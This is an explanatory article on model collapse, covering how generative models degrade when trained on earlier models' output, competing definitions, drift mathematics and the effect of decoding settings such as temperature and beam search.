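# Model collapse: what happens when AI models are trained on the output of earlier models

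## What recursive training is and what "model collapse" names

Model collapse is a decline in generative models that train on the output of earlier generative models. A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples from it. People publish a good deal of this output on the web, where developers collect much of their training data, so a new model may learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Model output is called synthetic data. All other data is called human data, though papers often call it "real" data.

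Researchers study the effect by deliberately training models on the output of earlier ones. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train a first model on an original dataset until it fits the data well, then generate a batch of new examples from it. They put some or all of the batch into the next training set, train a new model on that set, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds, called generations. Most of the disagreement in the field is about what else goes into the next training set and what to measure at the end.

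### A small example

Suppose a weather diary has 100 one-word entries: "sun" on 70 days, "rain" on 25, "snow" on 4 and "hail" on 1. One of the simplest generative models counts the words and turns each count into a probability. Sampling from the model means drawing words at random with those probabilities, and 100 draws make a second diary. "Hail" is in the tail of the distribution, its low-probability part, and the chance that the second diary contains no hail is about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 100).

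Suppose the draw comes out as 70 sun, 25 rain, 5 snow and no hail, and a second model learns from it. Language models in practice give every word some probability, so suppose the second model gives hail one chance in ten thousand and snow that much less. We can compare the two models by their test error, which is a model's average error on human data that it did not train on. For language models, the error on a word is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. On new human diary pages with the original proportions, the first model averages 0.77 and the second 0.81. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, which is 2.16 for the first model and 2.24 for the second. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

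So perplexity rose by about 4 percent while hail became a hundred times less likely. For this reason, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes population risk, which is test error averaged over the whole human distribution, from tail risk, which is the same error averaged over rare cases only. Tail risk can get worse while population risk holds steady.

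### Where the term came from

The name "model collapse" dates from 2023. That May, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and four colleagues posted a preprint originally titled *Model Dementia*. Anderson wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected to the title. The team could not think of a replacement, so they asked Google's chatbot Bard, which offered five. They chose "The Curse of Recursion" for the paper and called the effect model collapse.

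In July 2023 a team at Rice University posted a study of image generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, published at a conference in 2024), which named the condition "model autophagy disorder". Autophagy is Greek for self-eating, and the abbreviation alludes to mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle. The team considered its own term "more apt", according to Rice University's *Breaking MAD*. Neither group was quite the first to study the loop. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* credits Martínez and colleagues with the first study of it in diffusion models, the family behind many current image generators, where they saw the variety of the pictures collapse.

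The best-known account of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024. The paper supports its account with proofs for simple distributions and an experiment on a small language model, and it divides collapse into two stages. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance. The preprint defined late collapse slightly differently, as the model entangling different modes of the original distribution. A mode is a peak in the distribution, or loosely, a common kind of example.

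### Three data regimes

In the replace regime, the first model trains on human data and each later model trains only on its predecessor's output. The synthetic fraction, which is the share of the training set that a model produced, therefore goes from zero to one after the first round.

In the accumulate regime, each round's synthetic data are added to all the earlier data, including the original human set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this regime with replacement and argued that accumulation better resembles the web, where new material is added to the old. The human data stay in the training set, but their share shrinks each round. If all batches are the same size, half of the second model's training set is synthetic, as is nine tenths of the tenth model's.

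In the third regime, later rounds of training include fresh human data, as when a developer scrapes the web again and finds pages written by people among the generated ones. Alemohammad and colleagues consider a corpus in which a fraction *p* of the examples is human. A generation that draws *n* examples from it gets about *pn* new human examples, and the rest are synthetic.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data of round *t* as a mixture,

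Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) · D₀ + λₜ · pₜ,

where D₀ is the human distribution, pₜ is the current model's distribution and λₜ is the synthetic fraction. Setting λₜ to 1 gives the replace regime. For the other two regimes the formula is too coarse, since it does not specify whether the human part consists of the same old examples or of new ones from the same source. In the diary, keeping the original pages preserves one record of hail for good. New pages may bring more hail, and with them a better estimate of how often it falls.

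Real set-ups often fall in between. Some experiments keep the original human data but only the latest batch of synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe an "accumulate-subsample" variant, in which all the data are kept but each new model trains on only part of it. They think this may be even closer to actual practice.

### Eight definitions

By 2025, researchers were using "model collapse" to mean many different things. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand, looking for an explicit definition, either mathematical or a precise verbal description separate from the paper's results. Many papers had none, and some used the term in several senses without marking the change. The annotators identified eight definitions, which they group loosely into three families. The last column of the table below applies each definition to the weather diary.

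| Family | Collapse means | In the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Rising test error | A catastrophic increase | Perplexity shoots up within a few rounds |
| Rising test error | Any increase over training on human data alone | Perplexity goes from 2.16 to 2.24 |
| Rising test error | Divergence: error grows without bound over the rounds | Perplexity eventually passes any ceiling one cares to name |
| Deformed distribution | Variance shrinks toward zero | Every entry reads "sun" |
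| Deformed distribution | Modes disappear or blur together | "Rain" vanishes, or the model mixes up rain and snow |
| Deformed distribution | The tail disappears | "Hail" vanishes |
| Deformed distribution | Hallucinated data appear | "Snail" turns up, a kind of weather that no diarist ever recorded |
| Smaller gains from more data | The scaling law changes | Ten times as many entries help less than ten times as many human entries would |

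The scaling law in the last row is the regular fall in test error as training data, model size or computing power grows. A developer might encounter this kind of collapse without seeing any model get worse, because each new model would still improve on the last, but by less than the extra data should have produced.

Some of these definitions imply others. If test error diverges, it has also increased, and if variance goes to zero, the tail has also disappeared. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a model can stop producing hail but still produce a varied mix of sun, rain and snow. "Catastrophic" is the weakest term among the eight definitions because, as Schaeffer and colleagues complain, authors often don't specify how severe the degradation must be to qualify.

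The meaning of "collapse" can shift within one paper. The 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues defined collapse through lost tails and entangled modes, but it also applied the term to a language-model experiment in which perplexity rose and then levelled off, because later generations of the model produced text the first never would have. This second use matches the hallucination row of the table.

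### One figure, two verdicts

The clearest case of researchers talking past each other concerns a single graph in the paper by Alemohammad and colleagues. They shrank 70,000 photographs of faces to 128 by 128 pixels and trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on them. The model then produced 70,000 new faces. The second model trained on the photographs and these faces, then produced 70,000 more, and so on. They discarded nothing, so this was the accumulate regime, and the fifth model trained on the original 70,000 photographs and 280,000 synthetic faces.

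They scored each generation with the Fréchet inception distance. A separate image-recognition network turns real and generated pictures into lists of features, and the score is the distance between the two sets of features. A lower score is better. Schaeffer and colleagues read the graph as showing that the distance doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

Alemohammad and colleagues took this as a failure, writing that keeping a fixed set of human data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of quality or diversity. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the graph and concluded that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it, because the error plateaus at a fairly low level.

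Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also belonged to the second team, trace the dispute to different definitions of collapse. One side in effect counted any increase as collapse, while the other required divergence. A curve that doubles and then flattens meets only the first definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had noted the difference in a footnote. The Rice team's formal definition counts a loop as MAD if the expected distance to the human distribution grows with each generation. That distance can grow forever without passing a fixed ceiling, so a loop can be MAD without diverging.

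Under either reading, the graph also can't show whether divergence occurs, because it covers only about half a dozen generations and divergence is a claim about what happens as the rounds go on without end. A flat stretch that short is consistent with either a true plateau or very slow growth. The doubling is the firmer finding, and it matters to anyone who wants good pictures of faces.

Later work allows for both descriptions. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes "full" MADness, in which performance diverges, from a "mitigated" form, in which performance settles at a level worse than the first generation's.

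### Mode collapse and other neighbours

Mode collapse is an older term for a loss of variety in a model's output, and it can happen without recursive training, in a single run on only human data. Researchers first described it in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make examples that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the generator can end up producing only a handful of outputs that reliably fool it. Fine-tuning a language model for a narrow task can similarly reduce the variety of its output.

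The terms "mode collapse" and "model collapse" overlap because one of the eight definitions of model collapse, the loss of modes, is sometimes also called mode collapse. It helps to use "mode collapse" to describe a model's output, and "model collapse" to claim that generations of training on synthetic data caused that output. A narrow range of outputs in a deployed chatbot is therefore weak evidence of model collapse unless one can also show that synthetic training data caused the narrowing.

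Xie and Hu also distinguish model collapse from other related phenomena. In catastrophic forgetting, a network overwrites an old task when it learns a new one. Data poisoning requires an attacker who plants bad examples, whereas recursive training can cause collapse without one. Neural collapse is an orderly alignment of features that occurs late in a classifier's training and is often useful.

### Which definitions to measure against

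Researchers have surveyed the definitions but still don't agree on one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another, under which a model has collapsed if, in the limit, its fitted parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones with probability one. It argues that a developer runs an expensive chain of training only once, so population risk, which averages over many hypothetical runs, is of limited use. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) restates the list of eight. The families of definitions have lasted better than any single definition. As late as October 2026, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) sorts earlier results into eroded tails and diversity, rising predictive risk, and degraded scaling,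 which is close to the same three-way split.

Divergence is the most useful test-error definition for comparing data regimes, because whether the error diverges has a yes-or-no answer in a mathematical model. Counting any increase in error as collapse is too strict, but the size of the increase still matters because it measures how much worse a model does when synthetic data replaces human data. Lost tails and shrinking variance, which roughly match the early and late stages in the *Nature* paper, need to be measured separately, since the diary shows that losing a rare case barely changes the average. The scaling-law definition is relevant to a different decision, whether the next batch of synthetic data is worth training on at all.

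## How repeated sampling loses rare events

Even a model that learns perfectly can lose rare events, because its training set is a finite sample that may not include them. To isolate this effect, suppose that a learner copies the frequencies in its training set exactly. A word that makes up 3 percent of the set gets a probability of 3 percent, and a missing word gets zero. (The second model of the weather diary kept a small probability for hail, but this learner keeps none.) Suppose also that each model trains only on its predecessor's output, as in the replace regime. The only remaining source of error is random variation in the samples. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and rank it as the main source of model collapse.

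### A chain that ends with one category

If every training set contains M examples and a category has probability p under the current model, the number of times the category appears in the next set follows a binomial distribution with M draws and probability p on each. The category's new probability is that number divided by M. The next set depends only on the current model, so the loop is a Markov chain.

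The chain always ends with a training set that contains only one category. The next model then gives that category a probability of one, so every later set is identical. From any other state there is some chance, usually minute, that all M draws land on one category. Because the chain has finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero, and a loop that runs at least this risk in every round will eventually produce a single-category set. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this endpoint *total collapse*.

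Which category survives is random, but a category that starts with probability q has probability q of being the sole survivor. A category with probability p gets pM copies on average, so its expected probability after a round is the same as before. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, points out that no systematic force therefore drives any word toward extinction. After any number of rounds, the category's expected probability still equals its starting value, q. At the end, its actual probability is either one or zero, which can average q only if it is one with probability q.

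Out of many runs of the diary loop, about 70 percent would end with every entry reading "sun", and about 1 percent with every entry reading "hail". Hail would disappear from nearly every run, even though its average share across all runs would stay at 1 percent.

### The same process in genetics

Population geneticists have studied this chain since the 1920s. In the Wright–Fisher model, which Ronald Fisher used implicitly and Sewall Wright explicitly, a population of fixed size replaces itself every generation. Each gene in the new generation is a copy of one drawn at random from the old generation. The variants of a gene, called alleles, correspond to the categories in a training set, and the individual gene copies correspond to the M examples. Geneticists call the random change in allele frequencies *drift*, and say an allele has reached *fixation* when it has replaced all the others.

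Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares drift to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages even though nothing selects against them. The loss is permanent, because a surname that nobody in the village carries cannot return by chance, and neither can a word with probability zero.

Several groups independently noticed the parallel with recursive training. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) described the loss of words from a language model as drift toward fixation, and said that researchers had largely overlooked the connection. Riis then proved that the match is exact for a unigram model, which learns only the frequencies of single words. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, had set out to describe how human languages change and found that their equations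 were the ones geneticists already used for drift. Much of the mathematics of pure sampling loss was therefore available before anyone trained a model on its own output.

### Tails go early and variety goes late

When M = 1,000, a category with probability 1/1,000 gets one copy per round on average. The chance that it gets none in the first round is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, roughly the same as for hail in the diary. A category with probability 1/100 gets ten copies on average, and its chance of getting none in the first round is about 0.004 percent. The chance of a miss is close to e^(−Mq), so it depends mainly on the expected number of copies, Mq.

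The risk builds up over the rounds. Each example leaves an average of one copy in the next training set, and the number of copies roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Let sₖ be the chance that a single example still has descendants after k rounds. Then s₀ = 1 and sₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−sₖ), which gives 0.63 after one round, 0.47 after two, 0.16 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. A category with several examples disappears only when none of them has any descendants left. The table applies this reasoning to a loop with 1,000 examples per round.

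| Copies in the original 1,000 | Missing after 1 round | Missing after 10 rounds | Missing after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 13% |

Overall variety falls much more slowly. One measure of it is H, the chance that two random draws from the model belong to different categories, which geneticists call heterozygosity. Drawing twice from a new model is equivalent to picking two entries, with replacement, from its training set of M entries. With chance 1/M, both picks are the same entry, so they match. Otherwise, they are two independent draws from the previous model, and the chance that they differ is that model's H. The expected value of H therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M each round. For M = 1,000, it takes about 693 rounds to halve.

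After 100 rounds, this loop has lost 98 percent of the categories that began with one copy and 82 percent of those that began with ten, while the chance that two draws belong to different categories has fallen by less than 10 percent. Like test error, that chance changes little when rare categories disappear.

### How fast rare words disappear

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, turned this reasoning into a general bound. A word that occurs c times in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k), so the number of rounds it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it first occurred. They conclude that forgetting relatively frequent words may take a very large number of rounds. For example, a word with 10,000 occurrences has a better than 99.99 percent chance of lasting 1,000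 rounds. By the same proportionality, a word with three occurrences is often forgotten within a handful of rounds.

How soon the first category disappears depends on the rarest categories. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) approximate the chance that a category has disappeared by round τ as e^(−2c/τ), where c is its initial number of copies. They then treat the categories as independent and combine these chances into a distribution for the first extinction. In one test, they simulated 100 categories of unequal size with a million samples per round. Although this gave an average of 10,000 samples per category, the first category disappeared after about 46 rounds, both in the formula and in the simulations. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, where the smooth approximation behind it is no longer accurate.

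Benati and colleagues also tested the formula on a small neural network. The network learned to predict sequences that moved between 30 states, and they retrained it on its own predictions until one of the states stopped appearing. They repeated this 100 times, which took 31,054 training runs. The first loss came after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula. In this setting, sampling noise explained the timing without the network's own errors, but such a small network on such a simple task is an easy test of the theory.

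Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained word trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. Each training set had 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and the loop followed the replace regime. After twelve rounds, 20 percent of the words outside the 1,000 most frequent remained in the Darwin training set, and 18 percent remained in the Melville set. Le predicted the same percentages by ignoring the trigrams and resampling words according to their counts, with no adjustable parameter.

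The trigram models' perplexity on human text also rose, by a factor of 7.7 for Darwin and 4.1 for Melville, and by the last round the Darwin model was writing strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Drift acts on combinations of words as well as on single words, and most combinations are rarer than the words in them. Some models fall back on a shorter context when they have never seen the longer one. In these models, according to Riis, a distinctive phrase loses the context that allowed the model to reproduce it, and a more generic continuation replaces it, even though all the words of the phrase may survive.

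Predictions based on drift alone are less accurate for a pretrained network. Le also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on successive rounds of its own output, starting each round from the original pretrained weights. After ten rounds, 59 percent of the rare words remained, compared with a predicted 33 percent, probably because the pretrained weights supply rare words that are missing from the latest training set. Pure sampling is best treated as a baseline, since actual models can lose rare events faster or slower than it predicts.

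### What happens to a Gaussian

Many models deal with continuous quantities rather than categories such as words, and the standard test case for these is the Gaussian, or bell curve. The loop takes n numbers, computes their mean and variance, draws n new numbers from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and repeats. In their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues prove that if n stays fixed, the variance goes to zero with probability one and the expected squared Wasserstein distance to the original distribution goes to infinity.

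The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability in order to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussians on a line, its square is

(μₜ − μ₀)² + (σₜ − σ₀)²,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the original mean and standard deviation, and μₜ and σₜ are the ones after t rounds. At first sight the theorem is puzzling, since it has the distribution shrinking to a point and also getting infinitely far away.

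The variance shrinks because each round multiplies it by a random factor. This factor equals one on average, because the variance estimate is unbiased, but a variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends at 99 percent of its starting value. Over many rounds, the typical variance depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is about −1/(n − 1) for n samples. After t rounds, the typical variance is therefore about e^(−t/(n−1)) times the original. It halves every (n − 1) · ln 2 rounds, or about every 69 rounds for n = 100. Individual runs vary widely, and at round 69 more than a quarter of them still have a variance above the starting value.

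Suresh and colleagues show that the probability that σₜ still exceeds a threshold ε is at most (σ₀/ε) · e^(−t/(4n−1)). For n = 100, this guarantees at least a 95 percent chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 rounds. A typical run reaches that point in about 460. Both figures grow in proportion to n, and they list the gap between their bound and the exact time as an open problem.

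The variance shrinks toward zero in almost every run, but its average over all runs stays equal to the original variance. After 1,000 rounds with n = 100, the typical variance is about 1/25,000 of the original. About half of the average comes from roughly four runs in a million, in which the variance has grown more than 20,000-fold.

These rare runs also explain the infinite distance. In each round, the new mean differs from the old one by a random step with variance σₜ²/n. Since the average of σₜ² stays at σ₀², the expected squared displacement grows by σ₀²/n per round and reaches t · σ₀²/n after t rounds. In a typical run, however, the steps shrink along with the standard deviation, and the mean settles. *Context Collapse* proves that, in any number of dimensions and with a constant sample size, the mean and the Wasserstein distance both converge to finite values with probability one, even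 though the expected squared distance grows without bound.

For large n, the distance between the original mean and the value to which a run's mean converges, in units of σ₀, follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. About half of the runs end within 0.8 original standard deviations of the original mean, and about one in a hundred ends more than ten away. Because this distribution has infinite variance, the expected squared distance can diverge even though each run's mean converges with probability one.

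### Does the mean wander off?

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the theorem differently. They split the squared distance into one part from the means and another from the covariances, and argue that the distance diverges because the mean "randomly walks away" from the true mean. They accept that variance and tails are lost, but argue that this loss is unrelated to the divergence.

The proof correctly attributes the divergence to the term that comes from the means. The other term cannot diverge, but the proof wrongly has it going to zero. It goes to the total original variance (σ₀² in one dimension), because a distribution with no spread is still that far from one with spread. In nearly every run, the shrinking variance stops the mean from wandering, so it is misleading to picture a mean that keeps walking. The expected distance grows because of the few runs in which the variance stays large,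 so the two halves of the theorem are closely connected.

Two simpler loops in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* help separate the effects. In the first, the learner estimates only the mean, and the variance stays fixed at one. The steps never shrink, so the mean wanders indefinitely, with an expected squared error of T/n after T rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues' description fits this loop well. In the second, the learner knows the mean and estimates only the variance, so the mean cannot drift. The variance shrinks toward zero in nearly every run, yet its expected squared error grows without limit, as ((1 + 2/n)^T − 1) · σ₀⁴. Only a few runs with enormous variance can cause this growth.

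A developer who runs the loop once should therefore expect a loss of spread and a moderate shift of the centre. The expected distance is infinite, but almost no individual run resembles that average. *Context Collapse* goes further and counts collapse as averted because the distance converges. This is correct under the definition that requires the error to diverge, but the model still ends up producing the same number every time.

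Larger samples slow the shrinkage, and samples that grow fast enough prevent it from running to completion. According to *Context Collapse*, the variance is certain to collapse exactly when the sum of 1/Mᵢ over all rounds is infinite, where Mᵢ is the sample size in round i. The sum is infinite if the sample size is constant or grows in proportion to i, but finite if the sample size doubles each round. In the loop that estimates only the mean, doubling keeps the expected squared error below twice that of the first model, however many rounds follow. The thesis also simulates growth like i · log i as a safe case, but the sum is infinite there too. It grows too slowly for the 2,000 simulated rounds to show this.

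### How long total collapse takes

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the enormous sample sizes used in practice would delay collapse. For the categorical chain, they state that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. For N equally likely categories, the entropy is ln N. They put the stock of public human text at about a quadrillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and note that text and images have high entropy. They conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

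One can check the formula by tracing ancestry backwards, a method geneticists call the coalescent. Every example in a training set is a copy of some example in the previous set, so each has a line of descent back to the original data. Any two separate lines have a 1/M chance of meeting in each round. When j separate lines remain, j(j − 1)/2 pairs could meet, so the next meeting takes about 2M/(j(j − 1)) rounds on average. Adding these waiting times from j = M down to j = 2 gives just under 2M rounds. By then, every example descends from one original example, so only one category can be left. The exact solution by Baxter and colleagues contains the same rates, but with j as the number of categories that remain.

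Total collapse therefore takes about 2M rounds on average at most, however many categories there are at the start. The entropy formula has no such ceiling. For 1,000 equally likely categories, it gives 6.9M rounds if one takes the constant of proportionality to be one, as Schaeffer and colleagues do for uniform distributions. They report that their simulations confirmed the formula, but the ancestry argument rules it out once the number of categories is large. The correct expression for large samples is

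−2M · Σ (1 − qᵢ) · ln(1 − qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the starting probability of category i. With exactly two categories this equals 2M times the entropy, so the entropy formula does hold there. For the weather diary, with M = 100, it gives about 125 rounds until every entry is the same word.

The correction barely affects the conclusion about total collapse. With a quadrillion tokens per round, the ceiling is two quadrillion rounds, which is too many to be a practical concern. The correction does affect the claim about noticing the onset of collapse.

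Total collapse takes a number of rounds proportional to M, but a rare item's survival depends on how many copies of it are in the training set. An item with one copy has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, and an item with four copies has about even odds of lasting ten rounds. These odds are nearly the same whether the set contains a thousand examples or a quadrillion. A larger corpus protects any particular word because it usually contains more copies of that word. But frequencies in natural text fall off roughly as a power law, so a larger corpus also adds new names, facts and phrases that occur only once or twice, and some of the tail is always at risk of being lost in the next round.

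Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They note that one might care about how quickly tail information disappears as well as about total collapse, and they predict that future models will lose some real tail data, though they find it unclear how much and how quickly. Their figure of trillions of models is a fair estimate of how many it would take before every output is the same, but the first rare fact can disappear after one round.

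## How model errors and output settings narrow text and images

Unlike the learner in the previous section, a neural network reproduces its training data with errors, and developers usually choose settings that change how it samples from what it has learned. Drift favours no category over any other, but these errors and settings often favour the same outputs in every round. They can therefore narrow a distribution much faster than drift does, and larger samples may not help.

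### Two kinds of model error

Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides the finite sample. The first, functional expressivity error, arises when no model in the chosen family can match the distribution. Their example is fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. If the two have means of −3 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, a single Gaussian with the mixture's mean and variance peaks at 0 and makes values near 0 about 28 times as common as they were in the mixture. More data would not help, because no other single Gaussian fits better.

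Without other sources of error, expressivity error can occur only in the first generation, as Shumailov and colleagues note. The second model learns from a single Gaussian, which it can match perfectly with unlimited data and flawless training, so the distribution stays the same from then on.

Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective or biases in gradient descent. It would remain even with unlimited data and a family of models that could represent the true distribution. It can recur in each generation because every new model goes through training. A model that overfits may give high probability to regions where its training set had no examples. The next training set contains examples from those regions, and the next model learns them like any others. More flexible networks can reduce the problem or worsen it, because they can fit both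 the true distribution and the noise in the sample more closely.

### What output settings do to a distribution

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a separate procedure then picks one. Suppose that after "Our pet is a", a model gives "dog" a probability of 50 percent, "cat" 25, "rabbit" 15, "parrot" 8 and "snake" 2, and that these figures match human usage exactly. Picking words at random according to these probabilities would preserve them on average, but common output settings change them.

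*Temperature* (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T below one make common words more common. For example, T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling.

*Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and drops the rest. Typical thresholds are between 0.9 and 0.95, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). A simpler variant, top-k, always keeps the same number of most probable words.

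*Beam search* looks for the most probable text as a whole. At each step it extends a fixed number of partial texts by one token and keeps only the most probable results. For our one-word completion, it always returns "dog". For a list of the pets in seven unrelated households, it returns seven dogs, although only one in 128 random lists would contain only dogs.

*Guidance* is a setting for image generators that pushes each picture towards features that distinguish pictures with the requested label from pictures in general. It takes the chance that such a picture has the label, raises that chance to a power w, and multiplies the picture's probability by the result. Actual image generators only approximate this rule. Suppose the label "pet" applies to 90 percent of all dog and cat pictures, 50 percent of rabbit pictures, 40 percent of parrot pictures and 10 percent of snake pictures.

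| Setting | Dog | Cat | Rabbit | Parrot | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.1% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Beam search | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guidance, w = 1 | 57.4% | 28.7% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

All of this happens before any retraining. Even if the first model is perfect, the first synthetic dataset has a thinner tail than the human data.

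Developers have good reasons to accept this. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, found that beam search produced repetitive and generic text, while plain sampling drew on the unreliable tail of the model's distribution. In one example, plain sampling invented the word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species. Top-p was meant as a compromise, but it selects words by probability alone, so it removes real but rare pets as well as invented birds.

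### What happens when the settings repeat

To see the effect of the settings alone, suppose that every learner is perfect and has unlimited data, and that the loop follows the replace regime. The effect of temperature then compounds, because each round sharpens the distribution left by the previous one. At T = 0.5, the share of dogs is 73 percent after one round, 93 percent after two and 99.6 percent after three. A milder setting narrows the distribution in the same way but takes more rounds. Ten rounds at T = 0.9 have the same effect as one round at T = 0.35, leaving dogs at 85 percent and snakes at about one in 12,000.

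In this idealized loop, by contrast, top-p with a threshold of 0.95 removes snakes in the first round and then changes nothing, because the rarest remaining animal has a probability above 5 percent. In a real loop, sampling noise and model error would keep moving some words below the cut-off.

Alemohammad and colleagues studied a comparable setting for Gaussians, which multiplies the variance by a fixed factor each round before drawing new examples. Even a factor of 0.99 halves the variance every 69 rounds, about as fast as pure sampling with 100 examples per round. With a million examples per round, pure sampling would take almost 700,000 rounds to halve the variance, while a factor of 0.99 would still take only 69. The previous section's calculation that total collapse is trillions of models away therefore doesn't apply to a loop that sharpens its outputs.

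### The OPT-125M experiment

The language-model experiment in the *Nature* paper used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The pretrained model had a perplexity of 115 on these articles. Shumailov and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the human-written articles, and its perplexity fell to 34.

To produce the next training set, they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The model used a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step. A model without any error would have reproduced the original articles. They fine-tuned the next generation on the output, a synthetic dataset of the same size. They continued for up to nine generations and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

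The experiment had two conditions. In one, later generations received no original data and trained for five epochs, or passes through the dataset. The paper describes the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but does not specify the generation. If these points are added to the original 34, perplexity reached between 54 and 62, which roughly agrees with the paper's graph. In the other condition, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, for ten epochs. The degradation was minor, and the graph for this condition goes no higher than 42. Because the number of epochs also differed, the large gap between the conditions doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the original data.

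Even the models trained without original data scored much better than the pretrained model's 115, so they had learned part of the task from synthetic text alone.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first fine-tuned model to score the text that later generations produced. A growing share of that text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but a long tail of very improbable sequences also appeared, including some that the first model would never have produced. Their sample outputs show how both can happen at once. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with somewhat muddled sentences about Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Each item in the list is easy to predict from the one before, but the list is unrelated to the prompt and includes animals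 that do not exist.

Since repeated phrases were common in the output, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition caused the decline. They added a repetition penalty of 2.0, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. The penalty pushed the models toward less probable continuations, later generations did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repeated phrases were therefore probably not the only cause. But the penalty also distorts the output, since ordinary prose has to reuse words like "the", and the test does not show what would have happened with plain sampling.

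### How far the result reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that perplexity in the 2023 preprint's corresponding graph first rises, then falls somewhat and settles at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. In their view, this is not collapse if collapse means diverging error, lost modes or a lost tail. The graph does show no sign of divergence, but it is weaker evidence about the tail because the tail barely affects average perplexity. The shift towards more probable text suggests that some narrowing occurred.

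Because the experiment used beam search, it may overstate how much deployed systems narrow. Beam search is close to the harshest setting in the table above, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it as of 2026. Fine-tuning may have had the opposite effect. Every generation started from a model that had already learned English from human text, and the prompts came from the original articles, so human data still influenced the output even when the training set contained none. Shumailov and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change the model only moderately, but they decided against training larger models from scratch because of the carbon emissions.

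*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compares six output settings, including beam search, over nine generations of fully synthetic training. Beam search and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, caused the most severe collapse. With both, performance fell quickly and then began to level off, like the curve Schaeffer and colleagues describe. With random sampling methods, the decline was slower but roughly linear. The plateau in the earlier experiment may therefore partly reflect beam search, which leaves little variety to lose after the first few rounds.

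Random sampling did not preserve variety, though. At a temperature of 0.9, text diversity fell by 70 percent in both models tested. The calculation for the pets predicts a large loss at this setting, because slight sharpening in every round adds up to strong sharpening over many rounds.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) provides indirect evidence that overconfident text contributes to collapse. Language models tend to generate text to which they assign high probability, so the paper changes the training objective to make the next model ignore tokens it already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

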